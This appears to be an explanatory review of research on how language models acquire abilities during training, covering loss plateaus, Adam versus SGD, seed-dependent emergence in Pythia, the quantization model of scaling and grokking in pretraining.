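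Their explanation is again that one layer learns slowly until another has developed. In a small random sample, chance imbalances make the output layer grow sooner, and a larger output layer sends a stronger learning signal to the layer below. Small datasets with random labels gave a comparable speed-up, so the benefit does not depend on the labels being correct. Adjusting each layer's starting weights or learning rate removed much of the difference between small and large datasets, which also supports this explanation.

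Repetition risks overfitting here too. On the greatest-common-divisor task, networks trained on only a million distinct examples improved fastest at first but soon stopped improving. For language models, *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that using wiki text twice was only modestly worse than using twice as much new text, but that heavier repetition was substantially worse. These experiments measured average loss on text, which could get worse even if a particular ability appeared sooner.

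### Adam and SGD

The optimiser can change the length of a plateau more than any of these changes to the data. Zucchet and colleagues compared Adam and SGD on the regression task, using a one-layer transformer and a learning rate chosen by hand for each optimiser. On the hardest versions, Adam left the plateau almost 100 times sooner than SGD. According to the fitted laws, this speedup doubles when the sequence is four times as long.

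A likely reason is that gradients are very small during the plateau, so SGD moves slowly, whereas Adam rescales its updates and largely cancels the effect. This would also explain why doubling the sequence length roughly doubles the plateau with SGD, as in the simplified network, but lengthens it by only half with Adam.

Adam doesn't remove the plateau, though. Gopalani and Hu used Adam in their main experiments and still saw one. With SGD, they found a similar plateau at a learning rate of 0.1 and much longer ones at lower rates.

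The hundredfold difference may not carry over to other tasks or settings. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap* (Zhang, Islamov and colleagues, 2026) compared the two optimisers on text, images, DNA and graphs, after tuning the learning rate and momentum of both. It measured the final training loss, not the length of a plateau. For a language model with 50 million weights and large batches, SGD ended with a loss about 8 per cent higher than Adam's. The difference was about 10 per cent with another way of combining tokens in place of attention, so Adam's advantage does not depend on attention. With smaller batches the advantage shrank, and in some settings SGD did better.

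## Sudden gains in larger language models

A loss plateau in a small transformer often lasts until the network learns to locate the relevant tokens. Something similar happens in models trained on ordinary text. The best-known early case is the induction head, a circuit that continues repeated sequences. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) reports that language models develop these heads within a short stretch of training and become much better at using earlier text at the same time. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv et al., 2024) describes a comparable change in BERT, a model that fills in missing words, when some of its attention heads began to follow the grammatical structure of sentences. Researchers need many runs of the same model to learn how much the timing of such changes depends on chance.

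### Fifty runs from one family

Baherwani and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds each. Every run lasted 143,000 steps, with 154 checkpoints spaced 1,000 steps apart except at the very start.

Each test was a single prompt with one correct next token. For copying, the prompt contained a string of numbers and then the same string without its last number, which the model had to supply. In the other tests, the model had to finish a word that had occurred earlier in the text, continue a numbered list, or name the right person at the end of a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave the keys to". The onset was the first checkpoint at which the correct token was the most probable.

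At 160 and 410 million weights, all ten runs learned to copy. Some of the smaller models never did, and the others learned at very different steps, although they differed only in their seed. Even small models learned early to finish a repeated word. Naming the right person was harder, and most runs still could not do it at around the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million weights). On all four tests, larger models reached the onset earlier on average.

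All the models stopped training after the same number of steps, so anyone who tested only the finished models would see an ability that large models have and small ones often lack.

The probability of the correct token also rose sharply, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the jumps. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), the researchers' plain-language account, reports that in one run with 410 million weights, this probability stayed near zero for most of training and then climbed to about 0.6 within a very short interval. The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, which is too far to show the exact shape of the climb. Each gap is only 0.7 per cent of the run but covers about 2 billion tokens.

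A single prompt is also a narrow test of an ability. The onset varied between prompts for the same task, so average accuracy over many prompts would rise more gradually than the probability of the right answer to any one prompt. Three of the ten models with 410 million weights still failed to copy correctly on at least one of the prompts the researchers compared. The right answer to a particular prompt appeared suddenly, but the general ability to copy may have developed over a longer period.

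### Attention patterns from a later checkpoint

To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the checkpoint at the onset with the one just before it. An attention head's output is the product $SV$, where $S$ contains the attention weights and $V$ the information available at each position. The researchers ran the prompt through the earlier checkpoint but replaced $S$ in one head with the weights from the later checkpoint. Everything else, including $V$, came from the earlier checkpoint.

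Suppose a head in the earlier model spreads its attention evenly over 17 tokens. The relevant token then makes up only 6 per cent of what the head passes on. If the later pattern puts 90 per cent of the attention on that token, using it in the earlier model makes the head pass on 15 times as much of the relevant information, though its other weights haven't changed.

The researchers tested each head in this way, set aside those that had merely shifted their attention to the first token of the prompt, and chose the 16 that most raised the probability of the correct token. Replacing the patterns of these heads together recovered most of the gain, so the earlier model could answer sooner than it would have by itself. In the copying task, the model needed both parts of an induction head, one attending to the previous token and the other to the token to be copied.

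This is stronger evidence than a coincidence in timing because it comes from an intervention. However, the intervention makes the ability appear only one checkpoint earlier, and the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt. For copying, an attention pattern that points to the right token also supplies much of the answer. The later pattern also depends on every layer below the head, including layers without attention. The experiment therefore shows that the model had lacked the right attention pattern, but not that only the attention layers had changed.

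In 410-million-weight models, the sets of important heads for different copying prompts overlapped by an average of 23 per cent. This was nearly five times the overlap expected by chance, but the models still used partly different heads for different prompts.

The rest of the necessary computation was evidently already in place before the jump. Naidu and colleagues found the same in small transformers trained on algorithms. They could read the carry digits from the network's internal states while the loss on binary addition was still flat. Removing that information from networks that had learned the task lowered accuracy by 41 to 75 percentage points, depending on the length of the numbers. They call such internal quantities "quiet features" and leave open whether models trained on text develop them too.

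### Why larger models might be quicker

Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues used their artificial tasks with bits and coloured cells. Longer inputs made the right pattern harder to find in these tasks, although with only 8 input bits the network learned every one.

Larger models usually have more attention heads, and extra heads helped on both tasks. The researchers compare heads to lottery tickets because each one is another chance to find the right pattern. But the heads must not be too small. The 128 very small heads that were enough for the bit task learned much more slowly on the coloured cells, where the network also has to identify which of many rules applies and carry that information forward.

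Depth had opposite effects on the two tasks. One layer was enough for the bit task, and networks with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn it within 10,000 steps. On the coloured cells with 64 possible rules, every increase in depth helped. The lottery-ticket explanation is plausible for Pythia but not established, because its larger models have both wider states and, usually, more layers.

A further experiment tested whether artificial data can make abilities appear earlier in a model trained on text. The researchers trained models with 160 million weights on 10 billion tokens of web text. They first trained some of the models briefly on artificial sequences, either nested brackets or coloured cells. These models tended to learn to finish repeated words earlier, even counting the extra tokens. The preparation did not consistently help with numbered lists, and no model learned to copy within the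 5,000 steps. With one seed, only the model prepared on coloured cells learned to name the right person. The experiment used only four seeds, too few for firm conclusions when the onset varies so much by chance.

Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge the main limits of their work. Their language models all have fewer than a billion weights, and the abilities tested are elementary. In the artificial tasks, the relevant positions are fixed in advance, whereas an induction head must find them from the content of the text.

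### When some seeds succeed and others fail

Zhao and colleagues found that runs of the same size split into successes and failures on long additions. This split can look like a jump with size. Suppose, for example, that a successful run scores 90 per cent, a failed one scores 5 per cent, and the chance of success rises steadily with size.

| Model size | Chance of success | Average score | Most common score |
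|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 45% | 43.3% | 5% |
| 4 | 60% | 56.0% | 90% |
| 8 | 75% | 68.8% | 90% |

The most common score jumps between sizes 2 and 4, although nothing special happens there.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether all-or-nothing scoring caused the split between successful and failed runs. They scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which changes continuously, and the runs still formed two groups.

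There was also a real threshold, at a smaller size than the apparent one. No run succeeded with fewer than three layers or, in the experiments on width, fewer than two attention heads per layer. At those sizes a group of runs succeeded, but most still failed, and the share of successes then grew gradually with size. A researcher with only one run per size could easily mistake the size at which success becomes likely for the size at which it becomes possible.

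Training a large model from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with two trained language models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. They reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture, with different random weights each time.

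When 5 per cent of the training mixture came from MMLU, most of the smaller models scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. With 10 per cent, one group of models stayed near zero and the other reached at least 25 per cent, the score for guessing among four options. With more than 20 per cent, all 80 models scored around or above that level. The two groups at 10 per cent also appeared in the loss on MMLU, where a statistical test ruled out a single group. The loss on the training mixture did not split, so an ordinary training curve would not have shown which models had failed.

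The larger Qwen model's runs did not split at 10 per cent, and all of them reached roughly the level of guessing or better. But the larger model went through the data five times and the smaller one only twice, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Much of the models' gain also came from relearning the answer format, which they could produce before the researchers replaced their layers. The results are therefore evidence about how models recover an ability, and learning it for the first time may be either less or more random.

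In a third experiment, small transformers were trained to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" Two rules fit every such training pair: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary. The rules give different results for "The dog that can swim does bark". Three-layer networks scored around 70 per cent on sentences of this kind. With six layers, most seeds scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently.

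Baherwani and colleagues argue that larger models succeed more often because they learn the attention patterns sooner. This fits copying in Pythia, where some failed runs might have succeeded with more training. It explains the question task much less well, because a network that has settled on the wrong rule isn't just slower to learn the right one.

### How small jumps add up to a smooth curve

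If individual abilities arrive abruptly, it may seem odd that the average loss of language models falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a model learns many separate skills, each all at once, and that the most frequently needed skills come first. If a share $p_k$ of the text requires skill number $k$, they assume

$$p_k\propto k^{-(\alpha+1)},$$

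with α greater than zero. After the model has learned $n$ skills, the loss it could still remove is roughly proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$.

Suppose each skill lowers the loss from 1 to 0 on the examples that require it. If α = 1, the most common skill is required for 61 per cent of examples, the second for 15 per cent and the third for 7 per cent.

| Skills learned | Average loss remaining | Fall in the average from the next skill |
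|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.392 | 0.152 |
| 4 | 0.135 | 0.024 |
| 16 | 0.037 | 0.002 |
| 64 | 0.009 | 0.0001 |

Learning a skill always lowers the loss on the relevant examples by a full point, but by the seventeenth skill the average loss hardly changes. Over many skills, the average follows a smooth curve, and learning four times as many skills reduces it to about a quarter.

To apply this to model size, Michaud and colleagues assume every skill takes up the same number of weights. For training time, they assume the time it takes to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often the skill is needed. In the example, the tenth skill would take 100 times as long as the first. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that their model predicts the effect of size accurately but usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls with training steps.

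The idea works well on data built to match it. Michaud and colleagues trained a simple network without attention on 500 problems at once, some of which came up much more often than others. Each problem was to decide whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. The loss on each problem stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for more frequent problems, while the average loss fell smoothly.

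Results on ordinary text give weaker support for sudden gains. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million individual tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but more typically it improved at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on several skills, each learned at a different model size. However, the same gradual improvement would occur if models did not learn in separate steps, and Michaud and colleagues call the assumption of separate skills probably their riskiest. Some of the sudden drops might also be due to chance, as the results on seeds show, because there was only one run per size.

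They also grouped tokens that seemed to rely on the same parts of the smallest model, to see whether the sizes of the groups followed the predicted law. The measured exponent was 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, and the theory predicted 1.08. One group contained tokens that continued a numbered sequence. Baherwani and colleagues therefore included numbered lists among their tests, and found that this skill did appear abruptly.

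Kangaslahti and colleagues looked for hidden jumps without choosing the skills beforehand. Training moves the weights in many directions, and the effects of these movements on the loss can cancel out. If movement in one direction lowers an example's loss by 0.30 and movement in another raises it by 0.28, the total falls by only 0.02. They therefore estimated each direction's contribution separately and grouped examples whose contributions changed at the same time.

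In a model with 40 million weights trained on English Wikipedia, many groups corresponded to grammatical patterns. One contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, and its curve moved in the opposite direction to the curve for similar phrases in lists. In three-digit addition, more than a third of the groups had a turning point after the ordinary loss had levelled off, but none did when the researchers grouped examples by their ordinary loss.

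These turning points are not necessarily sudden gains in ability. The researchers locate them where a curve accelerates most, and even a gentle curve has such a point. The Wikipedia model's ordinary loss on the same examples stayed smooth, so its predictions did not suddenly improve. The method needs very frequent checkpoints, and so far the researchers have used it only on small models.

### Adding inferred facts to a real dataset

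None of these tests on text requires a model to combine two stored facts. Wang, Yue and colleagues found that networks trained on artificial worlds learned to combine facts sooner when the training data contained more inferred facts per atomic fact. In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) tested whether this also holds for facts from Wikipedia.

Real collections of facts rarely have a high ratio of inferred to atomic facts (φ). In a large random network of facts, the ratio for two-step chains can't exceed the average number of facts per entity, and it reaches that limit only if every possible chain appears in the training data. The dataset in this experiment, 2WikiMultiHopQA, started at a ratio of about 0.5. In earlier experiments by Wang, Yue and colleagues, slow generalisation required a ratio of at least 3.6.

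The researchers used a language model to write additional facts and questions. For comparison questions, such as whether two places are in the same country, they increased the data from 120 atomic and 60 inferred facts to 1,000 atomic and 8,000 inferred facts, or 8 inferred facts per atomic fact. For chains of facts, they increased it from 200 atomic and 100 inferred facts to 800 and 5,000, or 6.25 per atomic fact. They then trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch for up to about 300,000 steps and reported the best of three seeds.

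| Test | Original data | With added facts |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison, held-out combinations | 70% | 100% |
| Comparison, never-combined facts | 59% | 96% |
| Chains, held-out combinations | not reported | 93% |
| Chains, never-combined facts | 3% | 7% |

The results closely match those from the artificial worlds. The network could compare facts that it had never combined in training, but it could not chain them. The headline result of 95 to 100 per cent therefore applies only to comparison.

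It is less clear that the higher ratio caused the improvement, because the total number of facts also grew many times over. The facts were also written as short triplets, which are far from ordinary text. With full Wikipedia paragraphs, accuracy on facts that had never been combined improved only modestly. At a batch size of 512, 300,000 steps amount to about 17,000 passes through the 9,000 comparison facts and questions.

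Fully trained language models have some of the same trouble chaining facts. According to the survey by Pan and colleagues, Llama 2 models often recall the entity that connects two facts but then fail to use it for the second lookup. The survey also describes an experiment in which Biran and colleagues (2024) corrected some wrong answers by feeding a state from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gave the model a second chance to use what it had found. This agrees with the small-network results on reusing layers and helps explain the mechanism, but it doesn't show how suddenly the ability developed.

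### Grokking in a single pass?

Developers usually train language models on most of the text only once or a few times, whereas the main two-fact experiment of Wang, Yue and colleagues took more than a thousand passes over its training data. It is therefore unclear whether grokking can occur in pretraining. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for something similar in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion weights that was trained on its text roughly once.

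The researchers took ten evenly spaced checkpoints and examined four areas: mathematics, code, common sense and specialised science. They counted a training text as memorised from the step at which its loss became low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they briefly trained each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on standard benchmarks.

OLMoE reached low loss on different texts at very different steps, so there was no single moment when it had fitted its data. Benchmark scores began to rise steadily only after many texts had reached low loss, and this took more texts for mathematics and code than for the other two areas. Li and colleagues then paired groups of training texts with groups of similar benchmark questions. In the mathematics pairs they plotted, accuracy jumped some time after the loss on the texts had levelled off, a pattern they call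 "local grokking". The delay was longer for texts that the model had learned later.

Those jumps are sharp partly because of how the researchers grouped the questions. They focused on questions that the model eventually answered correctly, and grouped them by the checkpoint at which it began to do so consistently. Accuracy in each group must therefore reach 100 per cent at that checkpoint, even if the model improved gradually on the benchmark as a whole.

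In a single pass, a model can reach low loss on a text before training on it, because it has learned enough from similar texts. So low loss also doesn't mean memorisation in the usual sense, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work might have called this generalisation. They found a delay between predicting familiar kinds of text and answering benchmark questions, which are different tasks. In modular arithmetic, by contrast, training and test questions differ only in whether the network has seen them.

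Their evidence of change inside the model is more interesting. Each layer of OLMoE has many small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. After the loss on a group of texts had levelled off, the model increasingly sent those texts through similar sequences of experts. The change was strongest in the early layers, while in the last layer the sequences became more varied. So the model was still reorganising how it processed these texts after their loss had stopped falling, much as Nanda and colleagues had found in modular addition.

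Unlike the training loss, the similarity of these sequences closely tracked benchmark accuracy, with absolute correlations of at least 0.92 in all four areas. But each correlation uses at most ten checkpoints, and two quantities that both change steadily over the same period will correlate strongly whether or not one affects the other.

Pan and colleagues cite this study and the Wikipedia experiment together to argue that language models acquire multi-step reasoning through grokking. The evidence does not establish this. Li and colleagues measured general benchmarks and did not test whether the model combined stored facts, and the Wikipedia experiment used thousands of passes through a tiny dataset. Experiments on loss plateaus with fresh data probably resemble ordinary pretraining more closely. Even so, a single pass through pretraining data may expose a model to a well-known fact many times,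 in different texts.

### Size, time and compute

Many reports of sudden gains plot ability against training compute, which grows with both model size and the amount of training data. Ten times the compute could mean a model ten times as large, one trained on ten times as much data, or something in between. If the onset comes earlier in larger models, the compute at which it appears depends on how the developers divided compute between model size and data.

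Suppose that quadrupling a model's size halves the number of training steps before an ability appears, and that a model with 10 million weights gains the ability at step 400,000. Models with 40 million, 160 million and 640 million weights then gain it at steps 200,000, 100,000 and 50,000, respectively. If training stops at step 143,000, as it did for Pythia, the ability seems to require 160 million weights. If training continues to step 250,000, 40 million are enough. The ability doesn't appear at a fixed amount of compute either, since the largest model needs an eighth as many steps as the smallest but about eight times as much compute.

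A plot against compute can therefore show a jump in the wrong place, but this doesn't mean every jump is an artefact of the axis. The jumps in Pythia, like those within the single runs of Naidu and colleagues, occurred while model size stayed the same.

Wei and colleagues reported a threshold of 13 billion parameters for arithmetic in GPT-3, but it might likewise have been lower with longer training, different data or another seed. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need checkpoints from several runs at each size. The Pythia experiments provide such checkpoints for copying and numbered lists, in models less than a thirtieth the size.
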